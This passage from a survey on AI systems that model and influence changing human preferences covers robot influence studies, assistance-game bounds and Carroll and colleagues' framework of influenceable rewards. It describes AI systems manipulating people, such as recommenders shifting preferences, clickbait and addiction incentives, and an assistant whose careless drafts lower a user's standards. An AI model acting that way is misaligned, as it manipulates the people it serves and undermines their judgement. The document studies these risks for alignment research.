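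Xie and colleagues expect people to rely on only a few recent interactions, because human reasoning is limited. That seems reasonable for someone deciding where to aim a puck, but less so for someone who has spent a year learning where an assistant fails. But a long memory isn't always hard to model. Years of coffee drinking can be summarized as a single habit level, which a system could track. A majority vote over the last eleven rounds can't be reduced to one running count, because the system needs each round's result to update the count when that round drops out.

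*Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues, 2023) applies this kind of planning to people who operate a robot remotely. The hidden state is the operator's internal model of the robot, which the operator updates by acting and seeing what happens. The robot uses a model of this learning process to plan actions meant to make the person a better operator.

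Such a robot might act differently from one that only helps with the present task. For example, suppose an operator thinks that a full push of the joystick moves the arm 4 cm, when it really moves it 10 cm, and that each uncorrected attempt halves the error. The operator's estimate goes from 4 cm to 7, then 8.5, then 9.25. If the robot instead corrects every command so that the arm moves the expected 4 cm, the first task goes better. But the operator sees nothing surprising, so the estimate stays at 4 cm and the robot has to keep correcting.

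### When people stop responding as they used to

In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) study robots whose performance depends on what nearby people do. They define influence more narrowly than usual, counting a robot's behaviour as influential only if it both changes how the person acts and raises the robot's expected reward.

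They first tested an established method that treats driving as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds as well as possible. They rewarded an autonomous car for slowing down a human driver without crashing. The car's planner assumed the driver wanted to make progress and avoid collisions, so it predicted the driver would brake if the car moved into their lane.

Forty-five people took part online, choosing from a menu whether to yield or pass, and ten drove a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Each had 12 encounters with the car on a highway, 12 at an intersection and 12 at a roundabout. In the last encounter, the online participants passed the car significantly more often than in the first, and the simulator drivers got significantly further along the road (p < .001 for both). The exception was the online roundabout, where people rarely yielded from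 the start. The simulator drivers had practised alone until they consistently reached expert scores, so a general improvement in driving is unlikely to explain their change.

The car's model failed because it predicted the same response to the same manoeuvre every time. Sagheb and colleagues also call latent-strategy models like that of Xie and colleagues static. Those models are history-dependent, but the rule by which the strategy changes stays fixed. Sagheb and colleagues let that rule change as well:

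person's action = π(situation, z)

next z = g_short(situation, robot's action, person's action, z, φ)

next φ = g_long(situation, robot's action, person's action, φ)

Here z is the person's current strategy, such as driving defensively. The parameter φ describes how they react to the robot. For example, a driver might become defensive when a robot car cuts in. After the car has cut in many times, φ may change, so that the same manoeuvre makes the driver accelerate instead.

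The robot can see the positions of both cars and what the person just did, but not z or φ. It therefore keeps a probability distribution over z and φ and plans with the four steps above. Because some of the state is visible and some is hidden, the problem is called a mixed-observability Markov decision process. Such problems are usually too hard to solve exactly, so Sagheb and colleagues used a program that samples possible internal states and simulates what might follow from each action.

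They show that both older approaches are simplifications of this model. The Stackelberg method leaves out φ and assumes that the person knows the robot's planned actions. Latent-strategy methods hold φ constant and plan as if the person's hidden state would become visible at the next step, so the robot has no reason to take actions to learn that state.

One of the simulated drivers shows the benefit of planning for the long term. This driver gives way at first, but becomes aggressive if the car has cut in during more than three of the last six encounters, and becomes defensive again after a crash. A car that cuts in every time succeeds four times before the driver turns aggressive. A car that cuts in every other time never triggers the change, and could succeed 50 times in 100 encounters. If a planner ignores φ, nothing in its calculation favors holding back.

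In simulations with this driver, the new method slowed the driver more, caused fewer collisions and earned a higher reward than the Stackelberg method. But the test favoured the new method, because its model already included the two modes the simulated driver switched between, so experiments with people are more informative.

### The drone and driving studies

In the first experiment, 11 people walked back and forth across a room to build a tower of blocks while a drone repeatedly crossed their path. Each person had 25 encounters with a drone that used the Stackelberg method and 25 with one that used a simplified version of the new framework. The researchers measured how long the drone had to fly backwards to let the person pass.

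The simplified version looks only one step ahead. It treats φ as the person's beliefs about what the drone is trying to achieve, and maximises

expected task reward + λ · (the person's uncertainty about the drone's goal at the next step)

where λ sets the importance of keeping the person uncertain. In practice, the drone switched at random between yielding only when the person was very close and yielding when they were still some way off. The Stackelberg drone always yielded at the same distance.

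The Stackelberg drone spent significantly more time flying backwards than the other drone (p < .001). It also reversed more in the last eight encounters than in the first eight, which suggests that its influence faded, but this difference wasn't statistically significant (p = .09). The study is therefore better evidence that the drones differed than that the Stackelberg drone's influence faded. The comparison between drones also has weaknesses. The main test counted individual crossings, although crossings by the same person aren't independent. The drones also followed different rules for when to back away, so their reversing times could have differed somewhat even if people had behaved the same way with both.

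In the second experiment, 20 people drove in the simulator on a highway and at an intersection. Each person encountered each of three cars 30 times in each setting, for a total of 180 encounters. One car used the Stackelberg method, another added random noise to that method's steering and acceleration, and the third used the full new framework.

| Measure | New framework compared with the Stackelberg car | New framework compared with the noisy car |
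|---|---|---|
| Driver's progress, both settings | Lower (p < .001) | Lower (p < .001) |
| Collisions at the intersection | Fewer (p < .001) | Fewer (p < .001) |
| Collisions on the highway | No separate result stated | About equal (p = .87) |
| Drivers' rating of how predictable the car was | Lower (p < .05) | Lower (p < .001) |
| Drivers' rating of how much they changed their own driving | Higher (p < .05) | Higher (p < .05) |

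All three cars influenced drivers at first. As drivers gained experience, they found ways around the two cars that used older methods, but the car that used the new method was typically still crossing the intersection ahead of them at the end of 30 encounters.

Why the new method worked is less clear. It may have predicted how people would adapt, or people may have failed to work out what it would do next. The noisy car was meant to help separate these explanations, but its noise averaged zero and changed at every moment, so a driver could still learn its overall plan. A car that picked a plan at random for each encounter, as the drone roughly did, would have been a better comparison. If that car had done as well as the new method, the model of φ would have added little.

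Each drive started as soon as the previous one ended, although the researchers call these interactions long-term. The results cover dozens of short encounters, whereas a commuter who met the same car every morning for a year would have time to think about it and discuss it with others. The framework has also been tested only with one robot and one person at a time. Each additional person adds another z and φ to track, so the planning problem soon becomes too large to solve without further simplification.

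The two planning goals also differ. Nikolaidis and colleagues' robot revealed its weaknesses because it shared a goal with its partner. Sagheb and colleagues' drone tried to hide its goal, and their car slowed down drivers who earned points for making progress. The same mathematics can be used for either goal, so it doesn't determine whether a given influence is acceptable.

### Adapting without a model of how people adapt

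A system can also keep relearning how a person currently responds, without predicting how those responses will change. *LIMIT* (Christie and Losey, 2023) does this for interfaces that send signals through lights, sounds or vibrations. In one example, the interface has the location of a person's missing phone and must guide them to it with two strips of lights. It has no agreed code at the start, no information about what the person is trying to do, and no preset model of how they will read the signals.

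The interface adjusts its signals to maximise

information = H(action | situation) − H(action | situation, hidden fact)

where H measures uncertainty. If the phone is equally likely to be in any of four corners and the person always walks to the right one, the person's movements carry two bits of information about its location. If the person ignores the lights, they carry none. The interface learns from each response and keeps adjusting while the person learns to read it.

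In an online study with 37 people, participants found the phone more accurately with this method. In an in-person study, eleven people also did better with it than with an existing method. But the measure doesn't distinguish success from consistent failure, since someone who always walks to the opposite corner also provides two bits. The method relies on the person wanting to find the phone and correcting such mistakes. It therefore suits cases where the person and the system have the same goal and feedback is quick, but would help less in deciding whether to let an operator struggle now so that they perform better next month.

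### Preferences fixed in advance and preferences that respond

Each planner so far assumes something about how people change. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* examines what a person and an assistant can achieve under much weaker assumptions. In every round, the person has one of N possible preferences and takes an action, which may also serve as a signal. The assistant sees the action but not the preference, and responds. The preference can change every round, but the whole sequence must be fixed before the first round.

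The paper gives efficient learning methods for both players and compares their total reward with that of the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight. These methods guarantee that the players' average reward eventually reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of that benchmark. The shortfall from that level per round shrinks with the fourth root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. If the players agree on a code beforehand, halving it takes only about four times as many. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient method can guarantee a higher share of the benchmark in every such game.

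These guarantees depend on the sequence being fixed. An appendix considers an opponent who chooses each preference after seeing all earlier rounds, and proves that some loss is then unavoidable. The smallest example has three preferences and two signals. Suppose someone wants tea, coffee or juice, and can press one of two buttons. An assistant brings a drink, and both earn 1 if it is the right one. The argument has four steps:

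1. With hindsight, some drink was wanted in at most a third of the rounds. A fixed code that assigns the two buttons to the other two drinks would have been right at least two-thirds of the time.
2. Before any round, the opponent can work out from the history how likely the person is to press each button for each drink, and how likely the assistant is to bring each drink for each button. Suppose tea and coffee would each arrive correctly with a probability above one half. Then one button must bring tea more than half the time, and a different button must bring coffee more than half the time, because no button can do both.
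3. Both buttons are now taken, so each brings juice less than half the time. Whatever the players do, at least one of the three drinks therefore has at most a 50% chance of arriving correctly.
4. The opponent makes that drink the person's preference in every round. The players are right at most half the time on average, while the best fixed code would have been right at least two-thirds of the time.

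The expected regret is therefore at least one-sixth of the number of rounds, or at least 100 after 600 rounds, so the average regret per round does not approach zero. With N preferences and N − 1 signals, this fraction is (N − 2) / (2N), which approaches one half as N grows. The proof assumes that the players' random choices in each round are independent, given the history. If the players could secretly agree on a random drink to leave out each round, every drink would arrive correctly two-thirds of the time.

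The theorem concerns the full benchmark, whereas the positive results guarantee only 63% of it. With three drinks, 63% of two-thirds is 42%, so an average of 50% would still satisfy the weaker guarantee. With five drinks and four buttons, however, the same argument rules out that guarantee too. The best fixed code is then right at least 80% of the time, and 63.2% of that is 50.6%, slightly more than the players can achieve. With ten drinks and nine buttons, the guarantee would require about 57%, and the players can achieve about 50%.

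No real person chooses drinks to defeat their assistant. Someone who never wants the same drink twice in a row has preferences that depend on earlier rounds, but an assistant could learn this rule and use it. Most people's preferences probably fall between a sequence fixed in advance and the choices of a hostile opponent. The proof shows that a guarantee for such people needs some assumption about how their preferences respond to the interaction, and an update rule provides one.

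Regret is also a flawed benchmark when preferences respond to the assistant. It compares the assistant with other policies on the preferences that actually occurred, but a different policy would have produced different preferences. A music service that played only pop might have low regret with a listener who now wants only pop, even though another policy could have led the same listener to enjoy both pop and jazz. A fair comparison would have to simulate the listener's response to the other policy, which would also require the update rule.

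### Rewarding whole interactions

Language models usually learn from judgements of single answers. Chen and colleagues propose replacing this objective,

maximise the expected value of r(prompt, answer)

with one that covers the whole interaction:

maximise the expected value of Σ r(situation, person's action, AI's action; everything before)

The new objective differs in two ways. It adds up rewards over time, so an answer can be worth giving for its effect on later rounds. Each reward also depends on the history, so the same answer can have a different value at different times. For example, an explanation may be worth more to a developer just after the assistant has made a mistake.

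Suppose a coding assistant can either present its code with confidence or point out where it is unsure. The developer gives confident answers an average score of 0.9 and hesitant ones 0.8, so training on single answers favours confidence. But the developer checks confident answers less carefully, so over 20 tasks three serious bugs get through instead of one. If each bug subtracts 2 points, the confident assistant scores 20 × 0.9 − 3 × 2 = 12 and the hesitant one scores 20 × 0.8 − 1 × 2 = 14.

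Chen and colleagues also want the person and the AI to earn more together than either would alone. The accountant and her updated AI met this condition only after she had relearned its weak spot. Until then, they did worse together than either would have alone. A developer who tested them only in the first month would therefore reach the opposite conclusion from one who tested them only in the sixth.

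Adding up rewards over a long period doesn't by itself protect users. The simulated recommender that drove its users' preferences into one small region was also maximising a long-term total. In the coding example, the improvement came from counting the bugs. If the total had included only the developer's approval, confident answers would still have scored higher, by 18 points to 16.

Training on this objective requires data about how people respond over many rounds. Existing logs record how people responded to the old system, and a new system will soon lead them into situations the logs don't cover. Even with two options per turn, a 20-turn conversation has about a million possible paths. Developers could collect new interactions with real people, but this is slow, and the system's early mistakes may harm those people. Developers will therefore probably need simulated users.

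The air hockey robot shows how this can go wrong. It trained against another robot that shot precisely, and learned to block with the edges of its paddle. Xie and colleagues had hoped to test the full version with people, but people shot less precisely, and it missed too often. Only the version that didn't plan across interactions did well against a human, blocking 29 of 40 shots by one expert, compared with 18 for the standard method. A language model trained with simulated users could similarly come to depend on one of their habits, such as always reading a warning to the end.

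Planning makes such errors more likely to matter, because a planner looks for the actions with the highest predicted reward, and some actions rank high only because the model overestimates their reward. The learned model of recommender users likewise overestimated the value of the recommender that shifted users most. So a simulated user that reproduces old conversations well may still poorly predict how people will respond to a new policy. A better test is to change the assistant's behaviour for a small random group of real users, for example by having it express doubt more often, and check whether the simulation correctly predicted how their later choices would change.

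## Which version of the person an AI system should serve

Suppose the simulation passes such a test. The developer can then predict how each version of an assistant would change its users, but still has to decide which version to release. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a user, Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. The developer may know exactly why she changed her mind. Perhaps the assistant had soothed her worries about her health because that left her more satisfied than constant encouragement to eat well. But knowing the cause doesn't settle whether the assistant should place the order.

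### One person, several evaluators

Engineers often write a planning problem as a Markov decision process, which consists of the possible situations, the available actions, a rule for what happens next and one reward function. Carroll and colleagues extend this to a dynamic reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP, which has five parts:

- the situations the world can be in, s
- the internal states the person can be in, θ
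- the actions the AI can take, a
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next situation and next internal state
- a separate reward function for each internal state, R(θ; s, a, s′), where s′ is the next situation

Each reward function covers every situation, so a person in one internal state can have a view about what happens to them in another. For example, a sober person can have an opinion on what their friends should let them do when drunk. Carroll and colleagues call these versions of a person different "selves". Their model doesn't separate preferences from beliefs and moods, because current methods of learning rewards from feedback mix them. If no policy is best according to every self the person could become, the problem is "normatively ambiguous".

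A designer can treat the internal state as part of the situation and write a single reward function that depends on both, but the ambiguity remains because the designer still has to choose the function's values. Suppose an action turns a sceptic into a believer, and the sceptic would score that step at −100 and the believer at +100. The designer must give the step one number, and choosing the sceptic's because he was there first is already a decision to serve the sceptic rather than the believer.

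Carroll and colleagues also prove that once the designer has chosen how to score a whole history, an ordinary Markov decision process can express that choice. The state stores the history so far, and the reward is zero until the last step, when it equals the score of the whole history. This construction works for any scoring rule, so it gives no reason to prefer one over another.

### Showing Bob conspiracy theories

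In the paper's main example, an AI system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his original views. The original Bob rates each step −100 if the system shows him conspiracy theories and 10 if it does nothing. As a conspiracy theorist, he rates a step 100 if the system shows him the theories and −100 if it does nothing.

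The table shows the total scores when Bob starts with his original views. The present self scores each step by Bob's views at the time, the initial self by his views before the first step, and the final self by his views after the last one.

| Steps | What the system does | Present self | Initial self | Final self |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | Shows conspiracy theories | −100 | −100 | 100 |
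| 2 | Nothing | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | Always shows them | 0 | −200 | 200 |
| 3 | Nothing | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 3 | Always shows them | 100 | −300 | 300 |

If Bob's present self scores the outcomes, the system should leave him alone when it has one or two steps but convert him when it has three. Waiting a step before converting him would give a total of only 10 − 100 + 100 = 10. If his final self scores the outcomes, converting him is better even with a single step, because conversion produces the self that does the scoring.

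Serving Bob's initial self protects him here only because he didn't start out as a conspiracy theorist. If he had, the system would keep showing him the material under the same rule, and if something else made him doubt it, the system would try to persuade him again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob again every year what he wants wouldn't necessarily end it, because he would ask for more of the same each time.

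Changing the original Bob's first score to −1,000, to reflect how much he hates the idea, only raises the number of steps needed to make the conversion worthwhile from three to 13. He could increase the penalty further, but the conspiracy theorist could then raise his own scores in reply, and the model provides no way to tell which of them is exaggerating. Adding up scores from different selves assumes that they use the same scale, an assumption economists and philosophers have long disputed.

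### The would-be poet

Serving the initial self can also turn a person into someone who regrets the change. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man called Derek whose one great ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He never gets round to it, but an AI assistant could motivate him. If he did become a poet, he would dislike being one.

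An assistant that serves Derek's initial self will keep encouraging him to write for as long as it can. Derek the poet scores this life at −10 per step, so his total is −500 after 50 steps, and it has no lower limit. The change in Derek's preferences is a side effect of the assistant getting him what he initially wanted, not its aim, so ignoring his later preferences doesn't prevent the change.

Some people would say the assistant did right by Derek, since a life can be worth living for its achievements. Intuitions also change with the story. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone on the couch. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she resents when tired and welcomes once she has energy. Her example has the same numbers as Bob's, but many people who want the system to leave Bob alone would want the trainer to nudge Diana. If they are right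 in both cases, no formula that uses only the scores and the transition rule can give the right answer in both. It would also have to include how the change comes about and what it does to the person's life.

### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives a designer might choose. In the table, R(self; t) is the reward that a given self assigns to step t, and Σ is the sum of these rewards over the steps.

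| Objective | Formula to maximise | Motive | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ R(present self; t) | Whoever lives through a moment should judge it | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | Σ R(final self; t) | People judge best in hindsight | The system can create a favourable judge |
| Initial reward | Σ R(initial self; t) | A system that ignores later preferences has no reason to change them | Lock-in, or lasting unhappiness as in Derek's case |
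| Natural shifts reward | Σ over steps and selves of P(self at t without the AI) · R(self; t) | People change anyway, so use the selves they would have become | Can't aim for better preferences than these, and can still cause harmful change |
| Constrained real-time reward | Σ R(present self; t), if preferences develop exactly as they would without the AI | The present self is a safe judge if the system can't change it | Often permits only inaction |
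| Myopic reward | R(present self; t) for the current step only | A system that ignores the future can't plan to change people | Some influence pays at once, and the system is less capable |
| Privileged reward | Σ R(chosen self; t) | One self is the right judge | Someone must choose the self, and serving it can still change the person |
| ParetoUD | Find a policy no worse than inaction for any self, and that no other such policy improves on for one self without hurting another | No self should lose because the system exists | Often permits only inaction |

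The "natural" self in the fourth row is the baseline that the 2022 recommender experiment approximated with random recommendations.

These objectives lead to different behavior in the conspiracy and poetry examples. A system that maximizes real-time reward converts Bob, given three steps, but leaves Derek alone. Systems that maximize initial, natural shifts or myopic reward do the opposite. Maximizing final reward goes wrong in both examples. For Derek, the best plan under that objective is to encourage him until the last step and then stop, presumably so that he recovers his ambition in time to approve of the poetry. Under privileged reward, the system does what the self chosen by the designer would want. Only the constrained objective and ParetoUD avoid both outcomes without someone choosing a self, but they do so by never acting, which means they would also leave Diana on the couch.

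Developers' training methods may settle this question even if they have never considered it. A recommender that maximises clicks over a long period uses real-time reward, because each click comes from the user as they are at that moment. A developer who learns a user's current wishes, then trains a chatbot to satisfy those wishes over long simulated conversations, is using something close to initial reward. In standard RLHF for language models, people judge an answer after reading it. Carroll and colleagues compare this to final reward if each word counts as a step, since the answer can influence readers before they judge it. If each answer counts as one step, the same training looks myopic.

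These correspondences are loose, partly because they assume that the system can infer a person's internal state from what it observes. When it can't, the learned reward mixes the judgements of different selves and different people in proportions that nobody chose, and there is little reason to expect that mixture to be a good compromise.

### How far ahead the system plans

Three steps were enough to make converting Bob worthwhile, and Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result about real-time reward. Their theorem covers problems with a finite number of situations, no randomness and two selves, an original and a changed one. Only a particular action by the AI can cause the change, and nothing can reverse it. Suppose that

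average reward per step after the change − best average reward per step without it > ε

for some positive number ε, with each average taken over an unlimited future and scored by whichever self is present. Then, if the system plans far enough ahead, every optimal policy causes the change.

The proof relies on the change causing a one-time loss but a gain at every later step. If the total loss is C and the gain is g per step, the system comes out ahead after roughly C / g steps. With a loss of 1,000 and a gain of only 1 per step, that takes about a thousand steps, or 50 days for someone who sends an assistant 20 messages a day. Bob's example doesn't strictly meet the theorem's conditions, because he recovers when the system stops, but the arithmetic is similar. The theorem applies to both harmful and welcome changes.

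Planning only a short way ahead rules out influence that takes many steps to carry out or to increase the system's reward. It also leaves out the later losses from influence that increases reward immediately. Suppose a clickbait headline gets three clicks from a trusting reader, and an ordinary one gets two. After being disappointed by clickbait, the reader gives one click a day whatever the headline. A system that considers only today's clicks will choose clickbait for every trusting reader. Over ten days, starting with clickbait gets 3 + 9 × 1 = 12 clicks and ordinary headlines get 20, so a longer horizon would mostly remove this incentive. But a longer horizon could also create an incentive to get the reader addicted, which takes more than a day, so changing the horizon may replace one kind of influence with another.

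It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. Carroll and colleagues consider a recommender that picks whichever video has the highest predicted watch time for the whole session. It looks short-sighted because it makes one choice at a time. But suppose the developer repeatedly releases the system, collects data on how sessions went and retrains the predictor on that data. Each round measures the long-term results of the current policy and uses them to improve it. This is a standard procedure in reinforcement learning, and it converges on the best long-term policy if the predictions are accurate and the environment doesn't change. Real recommenders don't fully meet either condition, so how much they learn to influence people this way is an open question.

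### Giving every self a veto

ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. The "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability, which requires every self the person could become to rate the policy at least as highly as inaction. ParetoUD then selects the Pareto-efficient policies among those that pass.

The rule can permit useful help. In one example, Taylor can't decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The undecided Taylor, the Taylor who becomes a cook and the Taylor who becomes a teacher disagree about which career is best, but all three think that staying undecided is worst. The rule therefore allows an AI system to encourage either career, and Pareto efficiency forbids it from doing nothing.

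For Bob, the rule allows only inaction. Over three steps, the original Bob scores inaction at 30. Showing him conspiracy theories just once would lower the score to 10 + 10 − 100 = −80, so he vetoes every policy that shows them. Bob as a conspiracy theorist scores inaction at −300, but he can't veto it, because inaction is the benchmark that other policies have to match.

Kanwal and Tran reply that a rule this cautious would probably recommend inaction in many real situations. The problem seems to get worse as AI becomes more powerful, because the definition gives a veto to every self the person could become under some policy, including policies the system will never follow. A system that could turn its user into someone who hates all assistance would have to satisfy that person too. A designer could exclude such selves, but would then be deciding which selves count, which the rule was meant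 to avoid.

### A tutor and an assistant

Two more realistic cases help compare the remaining answers. In one, an AI tutor gets a pupil who loves football interested in mathematics, and a year later she often skips training to work on a proof. In the other, an AI assistant drafts reports for a man who at first insists on checking every source. After a year of fluent drafts, he no longer cares whether the sources support the text.

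In both cases the earlier self would have objected and the later self is content. Most people would probably still accept what the tutor did but worry about what the assistant did, so a good answer should either treat the two cases differently or explain why that reaction is mistaken.

A milder version of the second case is easier to judge, and one of Carroll and colleagues' numerical examples fits it. Suppose a demanding user gives a careful draft 5 and a careless one 0, while an undemanding user gives them 25 and 20. A careless draft makes the user undemanding for the next round, and a careful one makes the user demanding again. If the user starts out demanding, three careful drafts earn 15, while two careless drafts followed by a careful one earn 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. Real-time reward therefore favours careless work, although both versions of the user always prefer careful work. ParetoUD correctly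 favours careful work because both versions prefer it. It stops being useful if the undemanding user comes to find careful drafts tedious, since the two versions then disagree.

### Values from before the AI acted

Bill Hibbard proposed in 2014 that an AI should serve people's values as they were before it acted. This deals with the assistant directly, since it would be judged by the values the man held when he insisted on checking sources. But the pupil's original values would count against the tutor for replacing football with something she didn't care about at the time.

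One reply is that people can have preferences about how they change. The pupil may not want to do mathematics, but she may want to find new interests, and her parents may have hired the tutor for that purpose. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending their model so that a person can directly score the change from one self to another. The pupil could then approve of developing a new interest, and the man could object in advance to losing his standards. This helps only with changes that people foresee, and a pupil with no opinion about becoming a mathematician gives the tutor no guidance.

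Using a person's values from before the AI acted also becomes harder over time. If the developer measures the man's values again each year, his lowered standards become the next year's starting point, but if the developer never does, the assistant will eventually serve values he no longer holds. A child who has used AI systems since learning to read has no adult values from before those systems acted.

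### What a better-informed person would want

Another answer is to serve the preferences that a person would have if they knew more and thought more clearly. On this view, what the assistant should do depends largely on why the man stopped checking. If he doesn't realise that one source in ten is wrong, he would probably want to start checking again if he knew. If he knows and doesn't mind, better information won't change his preference, and the assistant would accept his lower standards.

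The tutor's case, like the jazz listener's, depends on whether the pupil discovered a taste or acquired one. If she would have liked mathematics all along, her informed self would have wanted the lessons from the start. But if the lessons created her interest, perhaps no facts would have made her want them beforehand.

In practice, nobody can ask the informed self. Carroll and colleagues point out that the philosopher Roderick Firth's 1952 version of this idea requires the ideal judge to be omniscient. Inferring informed preferences from behaviour is no easier. Tan and colleagues cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that, without knowing how people err, an observer can't recover what they want from their behaviour, even by favouring simpler explanations. Such an observer can't rule out that people systematically choose what they like least. Knowing the informed preferences wouldn't be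 enough either, because serving them could still change the person, as serving Derek's ambition did.

Tan and colleagues also argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and that some values may not be comparable on a single scale. If the pupil's attachments to her team and her new subject can't be compared, more information may not lead her to rank one above the other. They propose that AI systems should instead follow norms suited to their social role, and that everyone affected should help negotiate those norms. For example, a good tutor may interest a child in a subject by teaching it well, but not by making the child feel stupid for liking football, and a good research assistant keeps checking sources even when the boss has stopped asking.

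This answer fits common intuitions about both cases better than the earlier ones, partly because role norms cover how a change happens as well as who approves of it. But norms can also drift. Kanwal and Tran cite research in which generative AI improved individual creative work but made the work as a whole less diverse, and they say this reshapes shared standards of quality. If a whole profession gradually gets used to unsupported text, its idea of a good assistant may change along with the man's.

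### Changes the person endorses

A person can also judge the change. As Carroll and colleagues recount, Paul and Sunstein argued in 2019 that a nudge is legitimate if the person is better off by their own judgement afterwards. The tutor passes this test, but so does the assistant, because the man is happy with his quicker reports. Pettigrew objected in 2022 that a manipulative nudge can make the person approve of it. He suggested requiring that people consider the nudge beneficial both before and after it. ParetoUD extends this idea from single nudges to long-running policies.

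Pettigrew's test rules out the assistant, and at first seems to rule out the tutor too. But he distinguishes what a person values at the moment from an overall judgement that also gives weight to what they value at other times. The pupil can dislike mathematics today and still give some weight to her future self, who may love it next year. If that weight is large enough, she approves of the lessons in advance. Setting the weights is difficult, and an AI system that can change what people value may also be able to change how much they care about their past and future selves.

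Reflection is meant to be a stricter test than approval. The man might change his mind if someone showed him his old reports next to his new ones and asked which he would rather sign. His answer would be better evidence than his daily satisfaction, but it wouldn't be independent of the assistant if the assistant prepared the comparison or had already changed his idea of a good report.

### Limits on how preferences change

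Kanwal and Tran don't think any one self should have the final say. In their approach, constructive alignment, a system tries to improve an estimate of the person's well-being over time, subject to limits on how it changes them. They consider influence on preferences natural and unavoidable, so the aim is to govern it. They propose five constraints:

- Inner coherence limits conflict between layers of preference, from passing wants and practical goals to identity and lasting values.
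- Reflective endorsement limits how dissatisfied the final self is with what happened.
- Bounded influence limits how far preferences move from where they would otherwise have gone.
- Epistemic integrity forbids increasing the expected factual error in beliefs that shape preferences.
- Empowerment favours keeping the person's options open when the system is unsure what they want.

Reflective endorsement alone has the same weakness as Paul and Sunstein's test, since the final self may be a product of the influence. The other constraints are supposed to compensate. The assistant broke epistemic integrity if it made the man overestimate its accuracy, however satisfied he is, but not if he knows how accurate it is and has stopped caring. Inner coherence may not help either. His preferences conflict while he still values accuracy but keeps accepting unreliable drafts. He can end the conflict by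 going back to checking them or by giving up on accuracy, and the proposed measure counts both as improvements. Empowerment gives a more useful reason to intervene if he is losing the ability to check, because he would then find it hard to return to his old standards.

Bounded influence is the most precise of the five. It compares the person's expected preferences under the AI system with those under a baseline policy:

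gap at time t = distance(expected preferences with the AI, expected preferences with the baseline)

Neither the gap at any time nor the sum of all the gaps may exceed a set limit. Suppose that, on a ten-point scale, the AI tutor raises the pupil's interest in mathematics steadily from 2 to 8 over ten weeks. Without a tutor, her interest would have stayed at 2, so the gap grows by 0.6 a week and the weekly gaps add up to 33. Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education the right baseline may be a human tutor. If a human tutor would have raised her interest steadily to 6, the gap grows by only 0.2 a week and the total is 11. If the limit on the total is 20, the AI tutor is acceptable when compared with a human tutor but exceeds the limit when compared with no tutor.

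The choice of baseline could just as easily let the assistant pass. If the developer compares it with a rival product that lowers standards equally fast, the gap is zero. Kanwal and Tran also describe the limit on each gap as a limit on the speed of change, but the formula restricts the distance from the baseline at a given time. A system could move someone almost to the limit in one step and pass, while one that kept moving them slowly in the same direction would eventually fail. To control speed, the designer would have to limit how much the gap grows from one step to the next.

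Kanwal and Tran present the formulas as a sketch and leave the baseline, the distance measure and all the limits open. They acknowledge that a baseline without intervention is a poor guide when someone's preferences are already developing harmfully, as in addiction. If a pupil's friends have convinced her that girls can't do mathematics, her tutor shouldn't have to stay close to what she would have wanted without help.

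They would make the requirements stricter for systems with more influence, so a tool with slight and passing effects could keep a simple model of its users. But a developer may not know in advance how much influence a system will have. The assistant's drafts might seem harmless in any one week, and only a comparison over months with similar people who didn't use it would show how far the man's standards had moved.
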